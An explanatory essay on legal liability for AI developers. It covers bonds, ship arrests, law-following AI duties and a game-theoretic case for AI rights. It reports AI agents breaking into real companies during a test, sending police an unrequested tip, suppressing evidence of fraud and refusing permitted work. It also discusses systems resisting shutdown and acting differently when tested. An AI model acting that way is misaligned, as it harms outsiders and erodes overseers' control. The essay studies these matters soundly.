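A large company that fears liability could also hand its dangerous work to a small one. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that this is especially tempting when harm takes years to appear, as with chemicals that cause cancer in workers, because the small company may have closed by the time the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins studied the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when companies' exposure to lawsuits grew quickly. They linked this greater exposure to a rise in the number of small companies in risky industries, and concluded that large firms might be shedding dangerous work on a significant scale.

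Later economists have questioned this reading. Boomhower points out that comparing industries or firms of different sizes can mislead, because small companies may differ from large ones in skill and experience as well as in how much they can lose.

Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows that heavier liability can increase the number of firms even if all of them can pay for the harm they do. In one example, a firm that produces *y* units causes harm of *b* + *βy*² in an accident, so harm grows faster than output. The firm's cost per unit is then lowest at an output of √(*b*/*β*). If a change in the law makes firms pay for four times as much of the harm that grows with output, *β* quadruples and this output halves. Unless customers cut their purchases by at least half, the industry needs more firms. No firm in this model evades liability, and all take the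 right amount of care, so a growing number of small firms is weak evidence of evasion.

In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin studied unintended pollution releases in states that adopted strict liability for polluters at different times. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have taken on the riskier processes because they had less to lose, but the number of small firms did not necessarily grow.

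Sales of old oil wells are a more direct test, because researchers can follow the same well from one owner to the next. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman that tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. About 8% changed hands in a typical year, and the least valuable wells tended to go to buyers smaller than the seller. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later.

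Some of these sales make economic sense, because small firms often have lower running costs and can keep an old well going for longer. But sealing a well costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and a rich company may avoid that bill by selling the well to a poor one. A developer could do much the same by transferring an ageing AI system to a company with little money, though the developer would still be liable for its own earlier carelessness.

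Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, argues that hiring a contractor with few assets may also cost a company more than it saves, because a contractor with nothing to lose takes less care and causes more accidents, which lead to more claims. His example is the oil industry after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which greatly increased shipowners' liability for spills. Brooks found that the major oil companies then carried more crude oil in American waters themselves than before, both in total and as a share of the trade, although many observers had expected them to leave shipping to small operators.

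Hiring a contractor protects a company only if victims cannot hold the company itself responsible. An oil company whose name is on the cargo may expect to be sued, or at least blamed, even if another company owns the ship. The same is probably true of a well-known AI developer whose model runs inside another company.

### The ship as defendant

Lawyers call a suit against a ship an action *in rem*, Latin for "against a thing". Claimants can often sue both the ship and its owner. In the United States, a federal marshal arrests the ship, usually by posting a notice on board and keeping it in port. The owner normally provides a bond so that the ship can sail.

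None of this requires the ship to be a person, but treating it as one can let victims recover money that they could not get by suing the owner. In *The China* (1868), a steamship hit another vessel while under the command of a pilot whom New York law required the owner to take on board. The Supreme Court held the ship liable for the pilot's mistake. In 1901 the court decided that an owner in that position was not personally liable, so the victims of such a collision can recover no more than the value of the ship.

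A ship is thus usually an additional defendant, in the sense introduced for AI systems, and unlike an electronic person without a fund, it has some value unless it sinks. The claim also generally stays with the ship if the owner sells it. This prevents owners from using a sale to avoid liability for accidents that have already happened, which researchers worry about with oil wells.

Congress weakened the owner's side of this arrangement in 1851, when it passed the Limitation of Liability Act to help American shipping compete. After an accident, an owner can ask a federal court to cap its total liability at the value of the ship plus the money it was due to earn on the voyage. The court then stops other lawsuits and divides the capped amount among the claimants in a single case. The owner loses the cap if the negligence that caused the accident was within its "privity or knowledge", which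 for a company means its managers knew of the problem or should have discovered it.

The Act measures the ship's value after the accident, so the fund is smallest when the ship is a total loss. The Supreme Court decided in 1886 that the owner's insurance payout for the ship does not count towards the fund. Claims for death and injury can sometimes draw on a separate, larger fund, and the Oil Pollution Act sets its own limits for oil spills.

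### Transocean's petition over the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. Transocean owned the rig and was drilling for BP. The law treats a floating rig as a vessel, so three weeks later Transocean asked a federal court in Houston to cap its liability at about $26.7m. By then the rig, which Transocean had insured for $560m, had sunk.

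In September 2014, after a trial in New Orleans, Judge Carl Barbier denied Transocean's petition to cap its liability because the company's management shared responsibility for the negligence on the rig. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, the contractor that had cemented the well.

By then Transocean had agreed to pay the federal government $1.4bn in civil and criminal penalties, more than fifty times the cap it had requested. In 2015 it agreed to pay private claimants about $212m. It avoided much of the remaining liability because BP had promised in their drilling contract to cover compensation claims over the oil that escaped from the well.

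In the worked example, suppose a developer has a 60% chance of being liable for a $1,000m accident and can ask a court to cap its liability at $50m, the value left in the AI system. If courts grant half of these requests, the developer expects to pay $315m and takes low care instead of medium. Courts would have to refuse the cap in about five cases out of six to keep the developer at medium care.

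The "privity or knowledge" rule makes the cap less harmful than that, because shipowners whose managers inspect and maintain the ships are more likely to qualify for it. But the rule suits accidents caused by a distant crew better than accidents caused by AI systems, since a model's faults usually originate in training and testing, which the developer's own staff direct. If courts accepted that nobody in management could have known how a model would behave, developers would get the cap in the cases where better testing was needed.

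There is no clean measurement of how the cap affects safety in shipping, because shipowners have had it since 1851 and there is no obvious comparison group. Large tanker spills in American waters became much rarer after the Oil Pollution Act raised liability. But Price (1991), in *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, notes that the same law also phased in double hulls on most tankers, which would have reduced spills even if shipowners' liability had stayed the same.

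### How far this applies to AI developers

The leading AI developers are few, rich and easy to identify, so they resemble the largest fifth of Texas producers more than the smallest. Those large producers did not leave the industry more often after the bonding rule, and the American Economic Association reports no meaningful change in their violations. Requiring a modest bond would probably have just as little effect on a developer that can already pay for the damage from a break-in at another company. It could have more effect on a small deployer, or on an LLC with $20m that exists to run one AI agent.

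Even wealthy, prominent companies respond to limited liability. After *Bestfoods*, emissions rose by about 17% among subsidiaries of publicly listed companies, well above the increase for the whole sample. The rise was largest where the listed parent was close to financial distress, already had environmental debts, or paid its executives in ways that rewarded a volatile share price. Akey and Appel warn that the companies in these comparisons also differed in other respects. Still, an AI developer that is losing money and pays its executives largely in shares might respond similarly if it could confine a risky system to a subsidiary. An Ohio bill would address this by letting courts pierce the corporate veil when a company has deliberately underfunded such a subsidiary.

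The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI than its direction. Thousands of factories report their chemical releases every year, whereas serious AI accidents are rare and only a handful of companies could cause the worst ones. Factories and wells also stay in place, so regulators can find an orphan well years later, while a copied AI system may be running anywhere.

That difference also limits the usefulness of arresting an AI system the way courts arrest ships. A ship held in port can do no further damage, but arresting one copy of a model doesn't stop the others. If a court sold the system to pay the victims, the buyer would acquire a model that had just caused a serious accident. The court would do better to keep the model switched off and pay the victims from other funds, which somebody would need to have set aside beforehand.

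Rich developers, like small drillers, may be unable to pay for the largest harms they could cause. The Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP more than $65bn, which it could pay over several years by selling assets. An AI accident might cost far more. Suppose a developer with $500bn in assets could cause $5,000bn of harm. It already risks at most a tenth of the damage. If it could put the system in a separate company with $1bn and owe nothing further, it would risk only that $1bn. A further cap is therefore not harmless just because the developer already couldn't pay in full.

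No bond could cover a loss of that size either. The Texas bonds were also far too small to cover the worst accidents, since a blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, yet blowouts still became much rarer. The most likely explanation is that the rule made it expensive to operate with a bad record. Insurers could charge producers with bad records more because they could compare thousands of producers over years of violations. They could not do the same for AI, which has only a few developers and almost no history of large losses.

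## Duties without rights: the proposal for law-following AI

Bonds, liability caps and ship arrests all change what an owner can lose. A legislature could instead forbid AI systems themselves from hacking, committing fraud or injuring people, as the law already forbids humans. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes such duties without giving AI systems rights. The duties' effect on safety depends on what the developer would lose if its system breached them.

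### Legal actors that are not persons

The proposal concerns AI agents, which O'Keefe and colleagues define as systems that can do anything on a computer as competently as a human expert. If a developer trains an agent only to be loyal to its principal, the person or organization that gives it instructions, the agent may break the law whenever that helps the principal and the risk of getting caught is low. O'Keefe and colleagues call such systems "AI henchmen" and think there may be a market for them.

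A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The second refusal matters more for accidents. In the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic had given its models a lawful exercise, and they attacked real companies while trying to complete it.

The law would treat such an agent as a "legal actor", an entity that can act in its own right and owes duties, whether or not it has rights. Entities with duties and no rights are much rarer than those with rights and almost no duties, such as infants. The main precedent is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention for completeness and reject as a model. They also wonder whether people would keep withholding rights from AI agents that had become important to the economy.

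The proposal would impose duties on AI systems because they can read a law and change their behaviour to comply with it. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, a law requiring it to do so would be reasonable.

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and would not apply every law to every agent. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest for those that do government work, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits. They are unsure when private companies should face the same requirement.

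Shruti Rajagopalan raises a practical difficulty in the abstract of a new paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have always acted through human office-holders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such office-holder, so a legislature that gives it duties must also decide who is accountable for them.

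### What can follow from a breach

An AI agent that owns nothing cannot pay damages. Nobody can put it in prison, and if it expects to be shut down anyway, a penalty may not deter it. Imposing a legal duty on the agent can still have consequences for the people who build and use it.

Courts could use the duty to judge the developer's work. American courts often treat violating a safety law as negligence in itself, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that developing or using an AI henchman could count as negligent in the same way. They would also consider letting victims recover purely financial losses caused by an AI agent's illegal actions. That would remove what may be the biggest obstacle to compensation for the companies that AI models broke into in 2026.

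A single illegal act would not prove that an agent is a henchman, because O'Keefe and colleagues expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally. Victims might still need evidence about how the agent was trained. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would avoid this problem by basing liability on the illegal act itself. Developers of certain models would be strictly liable for some injuries to outsiders if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult did it.

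A regulator could also test each agent for obedience to the law and allow its deployment only if it reached a minimum score. O'Keefe and colleagues favour this for government agents in sensitive roles. For private developers they also discuss milder rules, such as a duty to publish which laws an agent is instructed to follow and how reliably it follows them.

A condition of this kind can work even if the developer never expects to pay damages. Suppose the developer in the worked example has a system worth $25m and can release it only if it passes a test that requires high care. The developer will spend the $18m that high care costs, because it still makes $7m. If medium care is enough to pass, the test gives the developer no reason to spend more than the $10m that medium care costs.

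Breach can also have consequences outside court. If an AI henchman tricked someone into a bad contract, the law could let the victim cancel it. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a certificate of law-following. Both rules would make lawless agents less useful to customers and therefore less profitable to build.

### Vicarious liability on the employment model

An employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Several scholars would apply the same rule to AI agents. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a court would therefore need to be able to call the AI agent's behaviour wrongful. Legal duties for AI agents would allow courts to do this.

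The victim of a break-in would then need to prove that the model did something that would be illegal if a human tester did it, and that it was doing the company's work at the time. Nobody would have to examine how the company trained the model. Suppose this raises the chance that the developer pays for the $1,000m accident from 60% to 90%. Its expected payment for the accident then rises from $600m to $900m, and high care becomes its cheapest choice.

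This result depends on treating the developer as the employer. If a customer puts the agent to work, the customer looks more like the employer, and victims may prefer to sue the customer because they would not have to prove carelessness. If the developer's chance of paying then fell to 30%, its expected payment would be $300m and it would take low care. Customers could ask developers to reimburse them, or choose safer agents, but few can inspect how a developer trained its model.

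Some customers will also have little money. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who starts a company with AI agents instead of staff and leaves them unsupervised. It notes that it might be difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable for what the agents do. A statute that names the developer as a defendant would avoid both problems.

Even then, insurance could weaken the incentive if insurers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), cyber insurance, which is arguably similar, does not seem to have improved companies' security much.

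### Objective standards for "risky agents"

Many laws require proof of intention, and AI programs don't have intentions in the human sense. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that this could make the use of AI immune from liability. They propose that courts, where necessary, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires proof that a human being acted knowingly or recklessly, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

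Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect their freedom. For example, someone who could go to prison for an innocent remark that frightened a stranger might stop speaking in public. A program has no such freedom to protect. They also argue that people should not owe a lower duty of care when they use an AI agent instead of a human one.

This would help victims of the 2026 break-ins, who struggle to show under the hacking laws that anyone at the developer meant to enter a real company's computers. They would need to show only that the developer acted unreasonably, for instance by failing to check whether the test environment had an internet connection. Congress would first have to amend the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which rules out civil claims for negligently designed software.

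Ayres and Balkin would judge the people behind the program, so a careful developer can often avoid liability. In copyright cases, they would offer a safe harbour from liability to AI companies that have taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of infringement, such as filtering out copied text. In the worked example, the developer takes high care if courts require it and can recognize it, even though victims of a careless developer still have only a 60% chance of winning.

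If courts set the standard too low and accept medium care as reasonable, the developer spends $10m, owes nothing, and has no reason to do more. A developer that must pay for every breach still has a reason to take further precautions, even ones that no court would think to require.

### Operational Agency

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) offers courts a way to connect an AI system's acts to people without giving the system legal status. In one example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot sets up several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, nobody can sue the agents, and the developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool.

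Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine how the system works, using its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The court would then draw a causal graph linking the system's acts to the choices of its developer, the companies that adapted or deployed it, and its user, and divide responsibility among them.

During the break-in by Claude Opus 4.7, the model wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company. Under this approach, that reasoning would be evidence of foresight, and the fact that nothing stopped the model would be evidence about Anthropic's safety design. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also favour attributing an AI system's conduct to people and companies, and conclude that this achieves in practice what personhood would.

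Better evidence helps victims, but they still have to prove a human failing. If Operational Agency raised the chance of payment from 60% to 75%, the developer would still choose medium care. It would choose high care only if the chance exceeded 80%.

The table compares the rules, using invented chances of payment.

| Rule | Chance that the developer pays | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 60% | Medium care |
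| Developer pays for the AI's breach | 90% | High care |
| Victims mostly sue the deployer for the AI's breach | 30% | Low care |
| Objective standard that requires high care | 60% if careless, 0% if careful | High care |
| Operational Agency | 75% | Medium care |
| Only the AI is responsible for its breach | 0% | Low care |

The last row describes a statute that puts the duty on the AI system and releases everyone else. If the statute instead added a duty for AI systems and left other law unchanged, the developer would still face a 60% chance of paying and would still take medium care.

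### Punishing the AI system

Prosecutors could also charge the AI system with a crime. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered this idea for cases where a system does something that would be criminal for a human, but no identifiable person behind it has committed a crime. They argued that punishing the system could express society's condemnation and have some deterrent effect, and that the law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own. They still advised against punishing AI systems, because it would require radical legal changes and might have serious drawbacks. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with broader civil liability.

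Punishing the system deters its developer only if the developer loses something. A system without money cannot pay a fine, and deleting one copy of a model costs the developer almost nothing. Deleting every copy would cost the developer the model's remaining profit. In the worked example, if deletion were certain and were the developer's only loss, that profit would have to exceed $500m for the developer to take medium care and $800m for it to take high care. Developers often replace a model within months, so little profit might remain by the end of a long trial.

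A conviction might nevertheless satisfy the public that someone had answered for the harm, and reduce the pressure to make the developer pay. Some participants in the 2025 workshop on law-following AI similarly worried that the term "legal actor" could deflect attention from developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers are creating and directing a new type of actor, and that the law should require them to make it law-following. That answers the objection if the statute puts a duty on the developer as well as the AI.

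Other participants thought that an AI system accused of breaking the law would need some rights, such as a lawyer and an appeal. The workshop report also takes this view, but adds that such systems could probably have far fewer rights than most legal persons. Even limited procedural rights could weaken oversight. If nobody could alter a system before its hearing, for instance, the developer might have to leave a dangerous fault in place. Making the developer liable for the breach removes most of the need for these rights, because the developer then has its own reason to contest a false accusation.

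### Vague, conflicting and unjust laws

A law-following agent has to decide what the law requires before any court has ruled. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could predict how a court would decide, ignoring the chance that someone bribes the judge or hides evidence. Predicting rulings would not help with rules that rarely reach a court, including many that bind the executive branch. It also would not settle what an agent should do when one country requires it to hand over data that another protects.

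Even a familiar standard such as reasonable care is hard to apply. According to the workshop report, jurors judging whether someone was careless give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, and AI models share this bias. An agent that reasoned this way might have excused the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, whose failure to carry radios was normal at the time. Mihailis Diamantis would instead call an AI system unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the average for humans and AI systems doing the same thing. This test could work for self-driving cars, which cover millions of miles, but not where accidents are too rare to produce a meaningful average.

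Vague laws are a bigger problem for tests before release than for lawsuits afterwards, because a test needs a correct answer to each question in advance. Courts routinely apply vague standards to human conduct, and a developer that knows it will pay for breaches has a reason to keep its agents away from conduct that might be illegal.

Agents that obeyed every law would also obey bad ones. The workshop report compares automatic obedience to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law, as with traffic rules. Legislators may have passed some rules without expecting strict enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and that agents should perhaps take some legal risks. They also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent by reinterpreting a law, and suggest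 sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Limiting the duties to serious crimes and basic torts would avoid many of these difficulties and would probably do little harm to developers' incentives, since most conduct that could cause a very large loss is already illegal. But *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when a person does them become harmful when an AI system does them at superhuman speed or scale. Victims would need to keep the right to sue a careless developer whose agent had broken no law.

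### Agents that refuse too much

A developer that is liable for its agents' illegal acts but not for their needless refusals has a reason to make them overcautious. Customers give it a reason not to, because they will not pay for an agent that refuses ordinary work. The balance was already difficult to strike in early 2025, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 refused 85% to 99% of forbidden requests, depending on the test, but answered only 71% to 85% of permitted ones.

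A licensing test that counted only illegal acts could make the problem worse, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test should also include lawful requests that look suspicious, and count refusing them as an error. Wrong refusals can also be dangerous. In the workshop report's example, an autonomous weapon refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it.

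Refusal is easier to oversee than independent action. When an agent stops work, its principal can investigate or give the task to someone else. But some laws require people to act, for example by reporting a crime. An agent that followed such a law on its own might contact the authorities because of a mistake, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an unrequested tip. A legislature could avoid this by limiting agents' duties to refusal.

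### Do AI models obey the law now?

An AI model that can state a legal rule may still break it. OpenAI's o3 model had earned several A+ grades in law school exams by 2025, so knowledge of the law is no longer the main obstacle to law-following AI. Hernandez Delgado (2025) objects in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that developers cannot program obedience into a trained model the way they can program a fixed rule into ordinary software.

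In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this by having twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and buy printer toner under a fictional environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with the right environmental certificate charged $5,200. Across twelve combinations of wording and penalty, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

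Ten of the models always complied when the instructions said that the regulation required a certified supplier but mentioned no penalty. Okamoto and colleagues then added to the instructions that an audit was unlikely to catch the company and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, and it returned to 100% when the fine was larger and more likely. Telling an agent about a weak penalty can therefore make it less obedient. A penalty on the developer avoids this problem because it works through training, so the agent does not need to know about it.

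An urgent deadline reduced compliance the most. When it was combined with a small fine and no general instruction to obey the law, every model complied 9% of the time or less. The instructions in that version mentioned the regulation without ordering anyone to follow it, so a human buyer might also have been unsure what to do. But when Okamoto and colleagues added an order to follow all laws whatever the user asked, compliance recovered fully in only one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

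The regulation appeared in the models' stated reasoning in 96% of about 6,700 violations. If developers had to keep records of this reasoning, victims would find it easier to prove a breach.

The Aithos Foundation's *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) describes tests in which a company's instructions led an agent towards breaking European Union law. In one case, an executive told the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it was an AI. On average, the models avoided the illegal act in 31% of runs. When the foundation gave them the text of the law, told them to follow it and described the breaches to avoid, the average rose to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

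One reader objected that these agents were mostly following illegal instructions, so the results do not show that agents break the law on their own initiative. That is a fair criticism of the title, but a law-following agent should still refuse illegal instructions. Accidents like the 2026 break-ins need a different test. *EU-Agent-Bench* comes closer to that test because it gives agents harmless requests that they can fulfil lawfully or unlawfully.

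AI agents do not always refuse instructions involving serious crimes either. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told agents to suppress evidence of fraud and violence to protect a company's profits. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always did so, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused.

All of these are simulations, and few of the models are among the strongest now available. A model may also behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested, and a developer may train it to pass a published test. For licensing, regulators would need unpublished tests that resemble real work, along with checks on how agents behave after release.

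The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce the problem. The Aithos Foundation also checked how often models did things that their own developers' policies forbid, and the rate ranged from 2% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for xAI's Grok 4.3. The lowest rates belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose published rules describe how the model itself should behave. Other differences between the companies may explain part of the gap, but if training explains much of it, a developer that had to pay for its agents' breaches could make them less frequent.

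## Contracting, owning and suing: Salib and Goldstein's case for private rights

A developer that has to pay for its agents' crimes has a reason to prevent them, whatever goals the agents have. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future AI systems that act without human supervision. They argue that the law will have to deter these systems directly, and that penalties will fail unless the systems have something to lose. They would therefore let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and bring tort claims.

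Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They ask which rights for AI systems would make people safer, setting aside what the systems might deserve. They focus on the danger of a war between humans and AI systems, which is very different from the break-ins of 2026. But the capacities they recommend would also affect ordinary accidents, because they would change how much a developer earns from its systems and how far it can control them.

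### The starting game

The proposal covers AI systems that have goals at least partly different from people's, can predict how others will respond to them, and are moderately powerful, meaning that they might escape human control but could also lose a fight. Salib and Goldstein consider present systems less powerful than this, because people can still reliably switch them off.

The law lets a developer delete or retrain any system it owns, and courts and police would help it do so. The developer often has a good commercial reason to replace a system, since one that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80%. But a deleted system cannot achieve its goals, so a system that can plan ahead has a reason to resist.

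Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game with two players, humans and AIs. Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as a human attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

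If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding off. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000.

The figures are invented, and only their order matters for this result. They reflect an assumption that attacking is easier than defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

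Salib and Goldstein also notice that the developer gains from shutting down a disappointing system, while most of the risk that the system retaliates falls on everybody else. The same problem arises with any accident whose harm the developer does not fully bear. Their game-theoretic model leaves this problem out because it treats all of humanity as one player.

### Why duties and a right against shutdown fall short

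Salib and Goldstein do not think a law against attacking people would be enough, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose. This objection is weaker against the duties that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, because those work largely through training and the people behind the system. The objection applies once nobody can control what the system does.

The next possibility is a bare right not to be switched off, deleted or given new goals. Humans could still make AI systems work for them around the clock, but could no longer destroy them. Salib and Goldstein suppose that this protection moves 1,500 from humans to AIs. If the AIs obey while humans exploit them, the AIs now get 1,500 and humans get 3,500.

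That outcome is stable. The AIs prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But this stability depends on humans being able to take 5,000 from AIs that do not resist. If war is more destructive and that amount is only 3,999, no transfer can satisfy both sides.

| What humans gain from AIs that do not resist | What AIs need in order to obey | What humans can give up and still prefer exploiting | Possible transfer |
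|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | More than 1,000 | Less than 2,000 | 1,500, for example |
| 3,999 | More than 1,000 | Less than 999 | None |

With the other figures unchanged, the right works only if the prize exceeds 4,000. At 3,999 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack.

Even the stable version keeps people safe only while they exploit the AIs. If people left the AIs alone, the AIs would gain by attacking, since they would get 5,000 instead of 3,000. The AIs would also have good reason to doubt that the right would last. Humans would give something up every day to honor it, so they would be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they expected the AIs to become stronger later.

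### Trade as an alternative to war

Contracts can make both sides better off, so neither has to sacrifice anything for the other. Salib and Goldstein start with an ordinary sale. A buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 5, compared with 3 for an honest purchase, so without courts neither side would trust the other enough to trade. If the seller can sue, cheating yields only 2, so the buyer does better by paying.

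Courts could not enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other, because the winner of a war could ignore the courts or destroy them. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, people might let an AI system use some of their computers for its own purposes, and in return it might design a vaccine. If either side broke its promise, a judge could order it to pay.

In the article's game, each such bargain brings each side 3, and a surprise attack brings 5,000. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking.

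Contracts are of little use to an AI system that cannot keep what it earns, so Salib and Goldstein add a right to own property. Under current law, the system's owner could take all its earnings. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib gave the example of a future OpenAI model with a cryptocurrency wallet. If the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, emptied the wallet, the coins would legally be his to take.

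AI systems would also need to be able to sue in tort. If people were free to wreck an AI system's computers, they could force it to accept any terms by threatening to do so. Claims for deliberate harm are therefore essential to the scheme. Salib and Goldstein are less sure about claims for negligence, since a very capable system might protect itself from other people's carelessness more easily than they could avoid being careless.

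The rights on this list are far more limited than human rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems the right to improve themselves freely, the right to copy themselves freely, or comprehensive privacy, because all three could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it. They take no firm position on voting rights.

Salib and Goldstein cite two pieces of evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and in an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general idea, but they come from groups of people with similar abilities, neither of which could copy itself or become many times more capable within a few years.

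### Testing the arithmetic

The figure of 1,667 rounds is correct only if a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Most people and companies prefer to be paid sooner, and any trading relationship might end early. Economists allow for both with a discount factor, *d*, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. Endless trade that yields 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994.

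Whether this is a demanding condition depends on how long a round lasts, which the article leaves open.

| Length of a round | Time needed for 1,667 rounds | Highest yearly discount at which endless trade beats an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 4.6 years | About 20% |
| One week | 32 years | About 3% |
| One year | 1,667 years | 0.06% |

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in footnote 234 that they ignore discounting, and write that including it would generally only mean that more rounds were needed. That is true only for very patient players. With *d* at 0.9995, trade overtakes the attack after 3,583 rounds. But with *d* at 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

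Larger gains from trade would make this condition much easier to meet. If each round brought 30, *d* would only have to exceed 0.994. Salib and Goldstein expect trade with very capable AI systems to create enormous wealth, and if they are right, the condition may be easy to meet.

However, an AI system may expect to lose its chance to trade soon, because newer and better models would compete for the same customers. Salib acknowledged this problem in the interview and suggested that the first AI system with rights might ask people to promise not to keep building more capable rivals. Such a promise would restrict developers far more than most safety laws do.

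The article's appendix appears to show that trade can become worth more than a surprise attack much sooner, but it assumes that an attacker loses everything it earned in earlier rounds. The appendix uses a three-round game in which trade is worth 4 a round and a surprise attack is worth 10, so trading throughout brings 12.

Suppose attackers kept those earnings. After two rounds each side would have 8, and an attack in the third would raise the attacker's total to 18, compared with 12 from more trade. Both sides would attack in the last round and, because each could foresee this, both would attack in the first. A war might well destroy some past gains, but people would keep the benefit of a vaccine they had already used.

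Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end, so cooperation in their three-round example depends on the forfeited earnings. The assumption that earnings are forfeited matters less in a game with no fixed end, because future trade alone can outweigh an attack if both sides are patient enough.

Fear of attack can also prevent trade. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack as well, so the new rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein answer that players would choose trade under standard theories of how people choose between two stable outcomes. Under one of these theories, risk dominance, a player chooses the action that would do better if the other side were equally likely to attack or to trade.

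An attack then brings 3,000 on average, halfway between 1,000 and 5,000. Trade brings half of its total value, so it is the better choice only if that total exceeds 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 rounds. If the total is 5,001, trade is better only if the chance of being attacked is below about one in a thousand. In the appendix, the two choices are exactly equal at 6, although Salib and Goldstein describe trade as risk-dominant. A fourth round would break the tie.

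### What people could still sell to AI systems

Trade can prevent a war only if people still have something to offer, and Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to argue that they would. This is the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because the half hour she saves is worth $500.

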